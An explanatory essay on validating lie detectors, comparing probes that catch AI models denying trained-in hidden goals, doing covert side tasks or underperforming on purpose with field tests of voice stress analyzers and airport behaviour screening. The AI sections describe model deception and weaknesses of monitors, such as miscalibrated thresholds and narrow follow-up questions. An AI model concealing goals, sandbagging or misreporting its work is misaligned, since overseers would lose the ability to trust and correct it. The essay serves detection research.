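AI safety researchers are most concerned about lies from a model that acquired a goal during training and denies having it. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on such lies and on lies that models were prompted to tell. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing.

The researchers tested their detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, and all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This was encouraging, because earlier work had found that probes did poorly on a commercial Claude model. The detectors did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. The table gives median scores. Its prompted lies come from the models that the researchers used to build the 13.

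| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A text monitor with access to the models' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

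Part of the probes' decline comes from their thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75 percent of the time, but its classifications were barely better than guessing. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1 percent of replies to everyday instructions. That threshold was evidently wrong for conversations in which an auditor questioned a model about its own goals.

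To find out what had caused the remaining failures, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the instructions describing one of the hidden behaviours, without training it. Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did no better than before, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie in either model. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its failure on the trained model came from the training. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

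Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same models and one of their own. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and kept only the denials. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. The median AUROC rose from about 0.75 to 0.908, which largely reverses the earlier negative finding as far as ranking goes.

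The researchers also tested a simple baseline with no probe. After the denial, they added "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "No" and "Yes". This had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's. The models would still deny the goal if asked, but they gave a higher probability to "No" after a lie than after an honest denial. For these models, a user with access to those probabilities would have gained little from training a probe, although the probe did beat this baseline at catching side-task steps in the agent tests.

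### The same denial from two models

The strongest test in the paper compares a model that has the hidden goal and lies about it with a model that doesn't have the goal and gives the same denial truthfully. With the private reasoning removed, the axial probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

This design removes most of the shortcuts that have distorted other probes' results. Lies in a typical benchmark may differ from honest answers in subject, length, tone or the role the model is playing, and a probe can learn any of these. Here the text is the same in both cases, and the probe passed easily. Hollien and Harnsberger's team used a similar control, giving voice analysts only a neutral sentence from each recording, and the voice analyzers failed.

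The two models are still different, however, and each had its own copy of the probe. A probe could therefore succeed by responding to a difference between them other than dishonesty. The earlier comparison of denials within one model helps to rule this out. The possibilities with two models and two goals are as follows.

| | Denies goal A | Denies goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with goal A | Lie | Honest |
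| Model with goal B | Honest | Lie |

The denials in a column are about the same subject but come from different models, so a probe could separate them by responding only to which model was speaking. Those in a row all come from one model, but a probe could still separate them by responding only to the subject. Along the rows, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models. Its AUROC of 0.995 down a column comes from a single pair of models.

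Alternatively, the probe might respond to a familiar subject rather than to a lie about it, since each model's training covered its own goal. Testing a model trained to have goal A and to admit it openly would help to settle this. There is already some evidence against this explanation, because one model denied its goal to both enterprise and free-tier users, and the probe rarely flagged the free-tier denials even though the subject was the same. However, this also means that an auditor who happened to pose as a free-tier user would have learned almost nothing.

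### The follow-up question and the reasoning text

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are largely artificial. Other models wrote nearly all the transcripts, so a probe learns mostly from how its model processes lies that other models wrote. Only 5.5 percent of the transcripts contain reasoning, although current models often reason at length before they answer.

When the researchers left the agent's earlier reasoning in the SHADE-Arena transcripts, the AUROC of every probe on the small Nemotron-3 Nano model fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. The loss was at most 0.08 on the mid-sized Nemotron model and negligible on the largest. But in the test where a false answer key tempted models to change their exam answers, keeping the reasoning improved every score on the models they tried. A user would so have to test a probe on transcripts in the same format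 as the ones it will score.

The results also depend on the question that the researchers add before taking the probe's score. Changing the question moved a probe's SHADE-Arena AUROC by as much as 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. For BashArena the researchers chose "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because broader questions gave false positives in its long runs. This question describes the benchmark's design almost exactly, and an auditor who doesn't know what an agent might be doing can't count on having one that fits so well. On Kimi K3, asking more broadly whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.12, but the axial and EFC probes scored at least 0.97 with any of the three questions.

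The false positive rates in the agent tests also warrant caution. They are 1 percent by construction, because the researchers set each threshold using the same honest steps they used to count false alarms. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, thresholds set on one kind of conversation failed on another, and the thresholds for these probes could fail in a similar way in a new workplace. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves say that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

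### Compared with the tests of voice analyzers

Research on probes is already better than research on voice stress analysis in several respects. Hollinsworth and colleagues could retest Cooney and colleagues' models within months because the originals were public, whereas NITV declined to take part when the Air Force tested other voice products. AI researchers also compare their detectors with simpler alternatives, and publish the comparison when the alternative does just as well. They routinely test on kinds of lie that the detector wasn't trained on. The paper that introduced the "did you lie?" probe also reported its failures, which probably few vendors of voice analyzers have done for their own products.

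A weakness of both fields is that most of the lies are staged. The agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena worked on side tasks because the researchers told them to, much as Horvath's students lied about their cards because he had asked them to. Two tests of probes are partial exceptions. Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure but always left them an honest option, and the rate of deception ranged from none in 472 judged runs for Claude Opus 5 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China, which often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

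Those political answers were easier to classify than a random sample would have been. A judging model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers used only answers rated below 10 or above 90, which excluded most half-truths and evasions. Yoo and Skapars also removed responses that their judge labeled ambiguous. Leaving out unclear cases is reasonable when testing whether a signal exists, but a detector in use has to score them too.

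The developers of a detector also run most of the tests on it, as voice vendors did. In March 2026, FAR.AI's Deception Team wrote in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that the field had not explored generalization enough and needed better ways to validate probes. By October, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI were strongly recommending probes for any deployment of potentially risky models. That is sensible when probes supplement other monitoring, since they take little compute. It would be much harder to defend if a company used a probe's failure to flag anything as proof that its model had no hidden goal.

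Cooney and colleagues suggest splitting the work between a team that builds models that lie and a team that has to catch them without too many false alarms. The people who choose the lies then have no stake in the detector's success. But the first team still has to prove what its models believe, so the contest can only include lies that somebody already knows how to expose in at least one setting.

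## Field tests with an independent check on the truth

In a field test, people lie for their own reasons, unlike in most laboratory experiments and benchmarks. In early 2006, Damphousse and colleagues ran a field test of the CVSA and LVA at the Oklahoma County jail, asking newly arrested men about drugs and then testing their urine.

### The jail study

The team picked 356 men at random during booking. Of these, 331 agreed to an interview, and 319 also gave a urine sample in exchange for a candy bar. The interviewers asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours. They promised the men that their answers would stay confidential and would not affect their cases. The only room available was too small for two interviews at once, so the team used the CVSA for the first 12 days and LVA for the next 12. Each man was therefore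 tested with only one product, with about half the men in each group.

Two groups then read the output. The first was the interviewers, who had years of experience with surveys but none with interrogation, and had taken each vendor's six-day course. The second was certified trainers with police backgrounds, supplied by the vendors' side. Neither group knew the urine results, and the interviewers waited two months before they started so that they would no longer connect an ID number with a man who had looked intoxicated.

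Every participant took the same urine test, regardless of what the device had indicated. This design avoids the bias that comes from relying on confessions, and the National Research Council had recommended it for the polygraph.

### Why 85 percent correct is a poor score

On average across the five drugs, the new operators flagged 15 percent of the false answers and 8.5 percent of the true ones. They classified about 85 percent of answers correctly. Calling every answer true would have been correct 91 percent of the time, because 1,431 of the arrestees' 1,569 answers about the five drugs were true.

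The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), a summary written by one of the researchers, instead puts the accuracy of the two products at about 50 percent. That figure comes from the same data, plotted so that guessing scores 50 percent regardless of the base rate. Averaging the sensitivity of 15 percent and the specificity of 91.5 percent gives a similar figure, 53 percent.

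The 15 percent figure is slightly odd because it gives each drug equal weight. Only five men gave a false answer about heroin, and the operators flagged one of them, a sensitivity of 20 percent. For methamphetamine, they flagged 2 of 28, or about 7 percent.

### Recounting the pooled results

Damphousse and colleagues also pooled the answers about all five drugs for each product and each group of operators. Adding up the separate tables for each drug shows that some of the published totals are wrong. The table gives the published share of lies flagged, followed by a recount.

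| Operators | Lies flagged, as published | Lies flagged, recounted | Lies flagged, without doubtful marijuana cases | Honest answers flagged, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, new operators | 16 of 81 (19.8%) | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) | 78 of 763 (10.2%) |
| CVSA, vendor's expert | 7 of 36 (19.4%) | 7 of 36 (19.4%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) | 102 of 379 (26.9%) |
| LVA, new operators | 10 of 67 (14.9%) | 10 of 66 (15.2%) | 8 of 51 (15.7%) | 32 of 668 (4.8%) |
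| LVA, distributor's experts | 3 of 68 (4.4%) | 3 of 68 (4.4%) | 3 of 53 (5.7%) | 61 of 672 (9.1%) |

The doubtful cases are 34 men who said they had used marijuana in the past month but tested negative. The study counts these answers as lies. It seems more likely that most of the men misjudged the date, or that the drug had already left their bodies, than that they falsely admitted to drug use while in jail.

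The largest correction is to the first row. As published, the new CVSA operators flagged lies about twice as often as honest answers (16 lies, or 19.8 percent, against 10.2 percent of honest answers), which would be weak evidence that the device works. But the tables for the separate drugs contain only 7 flagged lies, while the other three numbers in that part of the pooled table match exactly. The 16 is therefore probably a mistake, in which case the operators flagged lies and honest answers at nearly the same rate. Leaving out the doubtful cases raises the share of lies flagged to 13.2 percent, but that is still only seven lies, about two more than the rate for honest answers would have produced. The sample is small, but it is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity much above 25 percent in this setting.

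NITV's expert flagged far more answers, both lies and honest ones. He appears to have done worse than chance, but this also depends on the marijuana cases. Without them, he flagged 26 percent of lies and 27 percent of honest answers. He also declined to read about half of the charts, mostly because the recordings were too loud. The microphone recorded nothing unless held directly in front of the man's mouth, and distorted the sound if held too close. NITV could reasonably blame the interviewers, but a police officer who had just taken the same course might have the same trouble.

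The published LVA figures have two smaller errors. The counts of honest answers for the new operators don't add up to the stated total, and the experts' total repeats a misprint that turned 17 false alarms about PCP into 1. Neither error changes the results much. The new operators flagged lies roughly three times as often as honest answers, the best result in the study, while the distributor's experts flagged lies less often than honest answers.

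### Did the new LVA operators detect anything?

Each man gave five answers, and those answers are not independent. Someone whose voice tends to set off the software can produce several flags, and a man who lies about one drug may lie about another. If the answers were independent, a difference as large as 15 against 5 percent would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The safer comparison counts each man once, as a liar if he lied about any drug and as flagged if the operators flagged any of his answers.

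Damphousse and colleagues made this comparison without the doubtful marijuana cases. With LVA, the operators flagged 11 of 40 liars (28 percent) and 14 of 95 honest men (15 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With the CVSA, they flagged 14 of 40 liars and 38 of 108 honest men, or 35 percent of each group. The operators flagged only seven lies in all, so at least seven of those 14 liars must have been flagged only for true answers.

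Besides the software's output, the operators also knew what each man had said, because they had to separate his answers from the questions to prepare an LVA recording. An admission of drug use is rarely a lie, so an operator who hesitated to flag admissions would beat chance without any voice analysis. A fairer test compares false denials with honest denials. The study doesn't report this comparison directly, but it can be calculated by subtracting the figures for men who tested positive from the figures for everyone. The results below are for the new operators, with both products combined.

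| Drug | False denials flagged | Honest denials flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 2 of 17 (12%) | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Cocaine | 8 of 40 (20%) | 21 of 219 (10%) |
| Methamphetamine | 2 of 22 (9%) | 30 of 251 (12%) |
| PCP | 2 of 9 (22%) | 16 of 296 (5%) |
| Heroin | 0 of 2 (0%) | 14 of 311 (5%) |

The operators flagged 14 of the 90 false denials. They would have flagged about 9 if they had flagged false denials of each drug at the same rate as honest ones. The difference is well within the range of chance.

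Damphousse and colleagues suggested that the products might do better on drugs that carry more stigma, since lying about those should cause more stress. The cocaine figures fit this idea but the methamphetamine figures don't, even though 39 percent of methamphetamine users lied, close to the 46 percent of cocaine users who did. LVA's results for heroin and PCP were each statistically significant, but they were based on flagging one of three lies about heroin and two of five about PCP, and the researchers advised caution about both results.

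### Agreement between operators

If the output contained a clear sign of lying, two trained people should find it in the same answers. Simple agreement is misleading here for the same reason as percent correct. Two people who each flagged 6 percent of the answers at random would agree on 89 percent of them, because both would usually say "truthful". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

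where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the researchers wanted at least 0.80.

Agreement (kappa) between the new operators and NITV's expert ranged from 0.15 for marijuana to 0.43 for PCP, and agreement between the new operators and LVA's experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.35. So the people who taught LVA mostly didn't find, in the same recordings, whatever led the new LVA operators to flag somewhat more lies.

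### Objections to the jail study

Both vendors had approved the questions and the test format in advance. The researchers had asked to use "yes" and "no" answers, but LVA's US distributor required the men to answer in full sentences. Its trainer reviewed the plan and wrote that it should work. After the interviews, the company's chief operating officer objected that full sentences made the speech forced and unnatural, and that the questions had come too quickly. He recommended collecting the data again. The researchers later discovered that the company had another product, Gate Keeper, designed for short series of yes-or-no answers, which it had not offered them.

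His better point was that the men faced no real accountability. The interviewers had told them that nothing they said could affect their case, whereas a murder suspect has a great deal to lose. Damphousse and colleagues reply that many men lied even though they knew about the urine test. This shows that they had some reason to lie, perhaps embarrassment, but not that they were as frightened as a suspect in an interrogation. The study is good evidence about screening interviews but weaker evidence about interrogations.

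The urine tests were imperfect too. To save money, the laboratory used only a screening test and skipped the more exact test that normally confirms a positive result. A man could also test positive for opiates without having used heroin. Some men who denied using marijuana may have forgotten using it, although the interviewers had shown them the questions beforehand. The men also lied less than arrestees in an earlier survey at the same jail, which left fewer lies to test the products on. These problems add noise that could hide a weak signal, but they are very unlikely to make an accurate lie detector flag liars and honest men at the same rate.

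### Benefit claimants in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried LVA on a much larger scale, in calls to people claiming help with rent and local tax. According to *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010), the software first measured the caller's voice during neutral questions, such as their name and address. The operator then read out a fixed script about income, savings and other circumstances. If the software detected a risk, a message flashed on the screen and the operator heard a beep. At the end, the operator put the caller on hold and decided whether the call was low or high risk, based on the alerts, the caller's manner and the operator's own experience. High-risk callers might get a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

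The London borough of Harrow started first, in May 2007, and soon reported savings of £336,711, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*. The council had classified 119 callers, 12 percent of the total, as high risk, and found on investigation that 43 of them (36 percent) were receiving the wrong amount. The flags were useful only if that error rate was higher than the rate among the other 870 or so callers, which the article does not give.

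The reported savings also changed over time. *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a post on the Ministry of Truth blog, which is very hostile to the software, traces press reports of £420,000 in May 2008, over £336,000 in February 2009 and £110,000 a month later. The largest figure assumed that 132 people who refused the assessment and 500 low-risk callers who reported a change in their circumstances would otherwise have cheated. Data that the blogger obtained from the department under freedom of information law showed 90 confirmed overpayments in Harrow over both phases of the trial, and the callers in 74 of those cases had not been high risk.

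After the first pilots the department called the results positive and offered another £1.5 million, as ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud* reported. The second phase was a better test, because staff also ran full checks on a random sample of low-risk callers, a little under a tenth of them. Of its 23 trials, the department judged five to be clear successes, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. The evaluation, as Ministry of Truth quotes it, also lists ten "weak positive" results:

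| Type of call | Trials | Strong positive | Weak positive | No positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes of circumstance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 23 trials gave a positive result of some kind, more than the 11 or 12 expected from coin tosses. In the pooled data, about half of the high-risk callers whom staff checked had a wrong claim, compared with just over a fifth of the low-risk callers. So the process as a whole may have separated wrong claims from correct ones to some extent, which the headline figure of five successes somewhat obscures.

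One reason not to credit the software is that follow-up was incomplete. In the second phase, staff fully investigated 1,634 high-risk callers but never followed up another 1,390. Some staff told the blog's author that they had skipped many of these because the callers were obviously genuine. If about half of the investigated claims were wrong and none of the skipped ones were, only about 27 percent of all high-risk callers' claims would be wrong, not far above the roughly one-fifth among low-risk callers. The real figure is presumably between 27 percent and half.

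The other is that the operators used a carefully designed script and their own judgment as well as the software's verdict. An earlier post on Ministry of Truth pointed out that no group of callers went through the scripted questions without the software, so the trials couldn't separate the software's effect from that of the script and the operators' judgment. The staff whom Adams and colleagues interviewed found the telephone call and the script the most useful parts. They considered the beeps unreliable, since background noise could set them off and sometimes they seemed to come at random.

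The checks in these trials showed whether a payment was wrong, so even a perfect score would not have meant that voice stress analysis could detect lies. Claimants can misstate their income or rent by mistake, and about one in 19 of the high-risk callers whom staff investigated was receiving too little.

The trials cost £2.16 million and covered 45,000 calls. In 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions gave up the plan, and a spokeswoman told the press that the system was not very good value for money. The department's *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) explains that it could not conclude that the method "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment". That conclusion is fair, because the results varied so much between councils. But the department had never examined whether the software itself contributed anything, and its evaluation did not rule out that the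 process might work elsewhere.

### Behaviour screening at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent far more on a method that used no software. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and chose some for extra screening. The agency began deploying SPOT widely in the 2007 fiscal year and had spent about $900 million on it by late 2013.

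In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the TSA had launched SPOT without first validating its scientific basis, as Security Magazine reported. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance or slightly better. It put their accuracy at 54 percent, the same figure as in Bond and DePaulo's review of untrained judges. It also cited a 2008 study by the JASON Program Office for the Defense Department, which found no compelling evidence that observers in a real operation can use remotely visible signs of fear or nervousness.

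SPOT had one field test in its favour. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security compared passengers whom officers had selected by SPOT's rules with passengers selected at random, a comparison missing from Harrow's early figures. The officers' choices more often led to outcomes that the study treated as signs of a high-risk passenger. However, GAO told Congress that the study used potentially unreliable data and that one of its outcome measures had problems. The department itself called the study an initial step, not designed to fully validate the method. Such a study also can't establish how many dangerous passengers the officers let through, because nobody learns the intentions of a passenger who flies without incident.

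GAO also found that referral rates varied in a way that raised questions about how officers used the signs. If the signs were objective, officers watching similar crowds should have referred similar shares of people.

The TSA later revised its list to 36 signs. It gave GAO 178 sources to support them, of which three contained valid evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. In another review that year, GAO noted that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its explosives-detection dogs but none for behaviour detection. One likely reason is that a tester can hide explosives in a suitcase and see whether the dog finds them, but has no comparable way to give a passenger a real intention to attack.

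### Checking verdicts on deployed AI models

A developer could test a detector on a deployed AI agent's ordinary work, using logs to check some of the agent's claims much as the urine tests were used in the jail. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, the logs show whether it ran them and what happened. Like the urine tests, this check works only for events that leave a record. Before counting a false report as a lie, the developer would still have to establish that the agent had seen the result.

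The British trials suggest how such a test could go wrong. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents passes suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Reviewing those sessions shows how many of the flags were justified, which is what Harrow knew about its 119 callers, but not how many cases the monitor missed. To estimate that, reviewers also have to check a random sample of unflagged sessions, possibly a large one. If one unflagged session in 1,000 contained a lie, they would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie.

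The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions the detector flagged, because a high score could persuade them that an ambiguous report was a lie. They should also finish every case they are given, including flagged ones that look innocent at first, or they will inflate the detector's apparent accuracy, as the British staff may have done. They shouldn't count several flags in one session as separate successes, just as five answers from one arrestee weren't separate successes. If reviewers normally see the detector's score while they work, a second group has to review similar sessions without it, since otherwise a good result may come from the reviewers' own judgment rather than the detector.

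## What vendors, police and insurers report

Companies that sell voice analysis rarely check a random sample of the people their products clear. Instead, they publish figures such as how many agencies use the product, how many suspects confessed after failing the test, or how much money an insurer saved. Even when accurate, these figures are weak evidence that the product detects lies, because a useless device could produce many of them too.

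### Three thousand police agencies

In 2024 a spokesperson for NITV, which makes the CVSA, told the San Francisco Chronicle that over 3,000 accredited law enforcement agencies depend on it, and that it was "silly" to think they would if it were no better than chance. Walker's *A Guilty Voice* retells the newspaper's investigation. NITV declined to provide a list of clients but claimed on its website that 270 agencies in California used the CVSA. The reporters found 26 agencies there that mentioned it in job listings or other documents. Seven said they had stopped using it or never had, and ten used it only to interview job applicants. Only two said they used it in criminal investigations.

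Even an exact count would measure sales, not accuracy. A police department discovers a CVSA error only if it later learns the truth some other way. It may never find out that it hired a dishonest applicant who passed or rejected an honest one who failed. Large buyers can also keep paying for something without good evidence that it works, as the US airport screening agency did with behaviour detection.

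### The studies behind 96 and 98 percent

NITV's best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2012 article by James Chapman and Marigo Stathis about criminal cases in which Chapman had used voice stress analysis. NITV has reported the result as an accuracy of over 95 percent, slightly above 96 percent, and 98 percent, and as an error rate below 1 percent. AntiPolygraph.org's *NITV Falsely Claims Peer-Reviewed Study Shows CVSA Is Highly Accurate* (2020) traces the article's history. The site campaigns against both polygraphs and voice analyzers, but it links to copies of the article and other documents that support its account.

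NITV gives the journal's name as *Criminalistics and Court Expertise*. A linguist could not find it in any index (*More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis*, Language Log). The journal is a yearbook of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, and it published the article in Russian. According to a book that is very favourable to the CVSA, at least two North American journals had already rejected the article.

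The study has more serious problems than the obscurity of its journal. The article doesn't name the device Chapman used. NITV said in a 2013 press release that it was the CVSA, but in an earlier paper on his cases, Chapman wrote that he had processed them between 1971 and 1989 with a PSE-101, a model of the Psychological Stress Evaluator made by a different company. NITV introduced the CVSA only in 1988.

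Chapman was not independent either. NITV's letterhead listed him as a director in 1998, and when he died in 2012 he was on the board of the association of CVSA examiners, which has close ties to the company. In 2011 he told a Vancouver Sun columnist that he had "no real connection" to NITV.

NITV's 96.4 percent figure is what it calls Chapman's "validated confession rate". As in the polygraph studies, confessions that follow a failed test can't show how often the test was wrong. Chapman also excluded contract criminals from this analysis, because they refuse to confess whatever the test or the evidence indicates. This raises the confession rate but doesn't show whether the device can detect their lies. The figure may mostly reflect Chapman's skill as an interrogator.

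NITV announced a newer study with the 98 percent figure in a press release, which European Business Magazine published as *Newest Study Finds the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer® to Be 98% Accurate* (2024). The study was at least four years old by then, since a pseudonymous forum poster had discussed it in *Shadows into Light* (Simone C., 2020). The poster wrote that Stathis was again an author, that she had received an award from the CVSA examiners' association, and that the authors had declared no conflict of interest.

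The researchers reviewed the cases of 82 people whom police had arrested for possessing child pornography or for travelling to meet a child they had contacted online. None had a known history of physically abusing a child, and none admitted to it at first. In interviews that included a voice test, 40 percent admitted such abuse and 80.5 percent admitted at least one sex crime. Police identified 87 previously unknown victims. If these figures are right, the interviews did a lot of good.

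The admissions don't show that the device was accurate. Every examination that indicated stress led to a disclosure that police could verify, which is apparently the basis for NITV's claim. But four in five of the people examined admitted to something, so even if the device had flagged people at random, about 80 percent of those flagged would have made an admission. Some admissions came before the test, so the examiner could sometimes have known the answer before reading the chart. A flag could also prompt the interviewer to press harder. To measure what the device contributed, police would have to interview similar suspects in the same way without it.

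NITV has also cited a study by Hopkins and colleagues (2005) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which found that voice stress analysis detected stress better than chance. Analysts examined recordings of real interviews and decided whether each person had lied. Confessions with some corroborating evidence usually established whether the person actually had. Language Log calculates that the analysts were right 63 percent of the time.

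| | Analysts said deceptive | Analysts said truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 198 | 73 | 271 |
| Truthful | 118 | 127 | 245 |

Sensitivity was 73 percent, with a false positive rate of 48 percent. This is better than chance and among the most favourable results for the industry, but far below 96 percent. Many of the analysts had long experience in law enforcement, and they may have heard more of the interviews than the parts they ran through the software. The study had no group of equally experienced people who listened without the software, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from the voice analysis.

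### What NITV told the courts

In 2002 NITV's executive director, David Hughes, swore in a court declaration that "The CVSA is not capable of lie detection." He wrote that people should use it only as an investigative device, to measure "brain stress activity". In 2018, while suing a competitor, NITV told a federal court that the 2012 study had shown that the CVSA's error rate was below 1 percent.

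Hughes made his declaration in a case about the interrogation of Michael Crowe, whose 12-year-old sister Stephanie had been stabbed to death at home in Escondido, California. According to Walker, police tested Michael with the CVSA in the middle of the night. He answered "yes" when a detective asked whether it was Thursday and "no" when asked whether he had taken Stephanie's life, and the detective told him he had failed.

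Police also told Crowe that the machine was more accurate than a polygraph and could detect his subconscious feelings, so he might be lying without knowing it. He began to doubt his own memory. Eventually he decided that his only way out of the room was to say "Yeah, I guess I did it", and he confessed falsely. In a study that used confessions to establish who had lied, his case would have counted as a success for the CVSA.

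Courts generally don't admit CVSA results as evidence, but they can admit a confession that follows the test. In 2007 a New Jersey appeals court upheld the use of such a confession. The defendant's lawyers had argued that police overpowered him by telling him the test showed he was untruthful. The court answered that he had signed a consent form and that the police hadn't invented the result. A certified examiner had read the charts and compared his conclusions with those of two other examiners. Their agreement supports the claim that the police didn't invent the result, but it doesn't show that the charts had anything to do with lying.

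### Complaints in California prisons

Raymond Whitall, a prisoner at Salinas Valley State Prison, accused guards of beating him in February 2017. The guards said he had swung his cane at one of them. The lieutenant who investigated found that Whitall's injuries didn't fit their account, and noted that arthritis in both arms would have made it hard for him to swing the cane as they described. In September Whitall agreed to a CVSA test. Under his consent form, the test was optional and would not affect the thoroughness of the inquiry. The examiner found signs of deception in one of six answers, Whitall's denial that he had hit staff with the cane, and investigators closed their inquiry into the alleged assault.

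Lawyers at the Prison Law Office, a civil rights firm, found dozens of complaints from 2017 that officers at the prison had allegedly closed using voice tests. According to one of the lawyers, Rita Lomio, officials tested prisoners but not the guards those prisoners accused, and tested witnesses who said they had seen abuse but not those who said they hadn't. They dismissed complaints whether the prisoner refused the test or passed it, so even a perfect lie detector would not have protected these prisoners.

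In 2018, the department told employees to stop using the CVSA on prisoners who complained about staff. Its internal affairs office could still use the test in misconduct investigations until 2023, when new rules restricted it to investigations of threats against staff. In 2024, after months of questions from the Chronicle, a spokeswoman confirmed that the department was moving to eliminate the CVSA. She also said the department had never used it to discredit a prisoner, which is hard to reconcile with Whitall's case.

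The prisons' own records could not have shown how well the CVSA worked. The department gave 4,706 tests to job applicants between 2021 and early 2023, but it could not say how many it had given to prisoners since 2021, because it didn't keep its investigative records in a form that made the number easy to find. It is therefore unlikely to know how often the tests were wrong.

### The 715 Afghan recruits

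Clearspeed's automated yes-or-no interview is meant to save clients time by letting them move people with low voice risk scores ahead quickly and look more closely at those with high scores. According to Clearspeed's *Technology*, the brain's reaction to "a question of consequence" measurably changes the voice in any language.

Clearspeed's main evidence of accuracy comes from Afghanistan, where US Special Operations Command wanted to keep infiltrators out of the commando forces it was training. In 2018 the company screened 715 recruits in 20 hours. It reports that its software identified everyone whom the existing checks had marked as a risk. It says the software also flagged eight more recruits whom the military confirmed as high risk, and another three who went absent without leave when told that they had been flagged. The company puts the accuracy above 97 percent, with no false negatives.

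In Fox Business's version, "several individuals flagged as high-risk later deserted." This is impossible to interpret without knowing how many recruits the software flagged and how many of the others deserted, and Clearspeed has published neither number. Suppose the software flagged 60 recruits, of whom three, or 5 percent, deserted. If 33 of the other 655 also deserted, the rate was the same in both groups and the flag did not predict desertion. If only three of the others deserted, flagged recruits were about 11 times as likely to desert.

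Even a large difference might not mean that the software had detected anything. The three men left after learning that they were under suspicion, which could frighten an innocent recruit as well as an infiltrator. To tell whether the software had identified infiltrators, the military would have needed to compare the men with recruits chosen at random and told that they, too, were under suspicion.

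The claim of no false negatives is the hardest to support. It requires knowing that none of the recruits the software cleared was a threat, and nobody could easily establish their intentions. Agreement with the existing checks isn't enough, because Clearspeed says those checks were failing. The 97 percent figure isn't informative without more detail either. If 21 of the 715 recruits were threats, a device that cleared everyone would have been 97 percent accurate.

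The Afghan project may also be the source of the company's claim to an official validation. Clearspeed's *Trust Dominance* credits the 97 percent figure to Special Operations Command, while the company's *Meet us at IASIU 2023* (2023) credits it to "a formal US Department of Defense validation". The 2023 page also mentions peer-reviewed research in which more than 91 percent of the software's risk assessments were correct, but gives no title, author or journal. Web searches turn up no published version of either study and no other independent validation of the product. The military may have evaluated the software privately, but outsiders can't check how the evaluators defined risk or decided who posed a risk.

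Speech researchers already doubted the figure when Clearspeed was called AC Global Risk. The Intercept asked several experts to review the company's public materials, and some called its claims "bogus". Björn Schuller, who works on detecting emotion in speech, said that nobody could detect lying from the voice with more than 70 percent accuracy. He thought the average human judge was about that accurate, although Bond and DePaulo's review found that people averaged only 54 percent.

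### Savings, speed and abandoned claims

Most of Clearspeed's recent evidence comes from insurers. The largest figure is from Allianz, and later accounts have changed it. Allianz UK (2025) reported uncovering £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025, up 34 percent from a year earlier, across more than 15,800 personal, commercial and specialty insurance cases. The company listed voice analytics as one of several methods, along with machine learning and cooperation with brokers. Fox Business reported that executives considered Clearspeed central to their strategy. In the same article, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, suggested that if such tools could help Allianz find nearly $100 million of fraud, they might help the government screen benefit claims and visa applicants.

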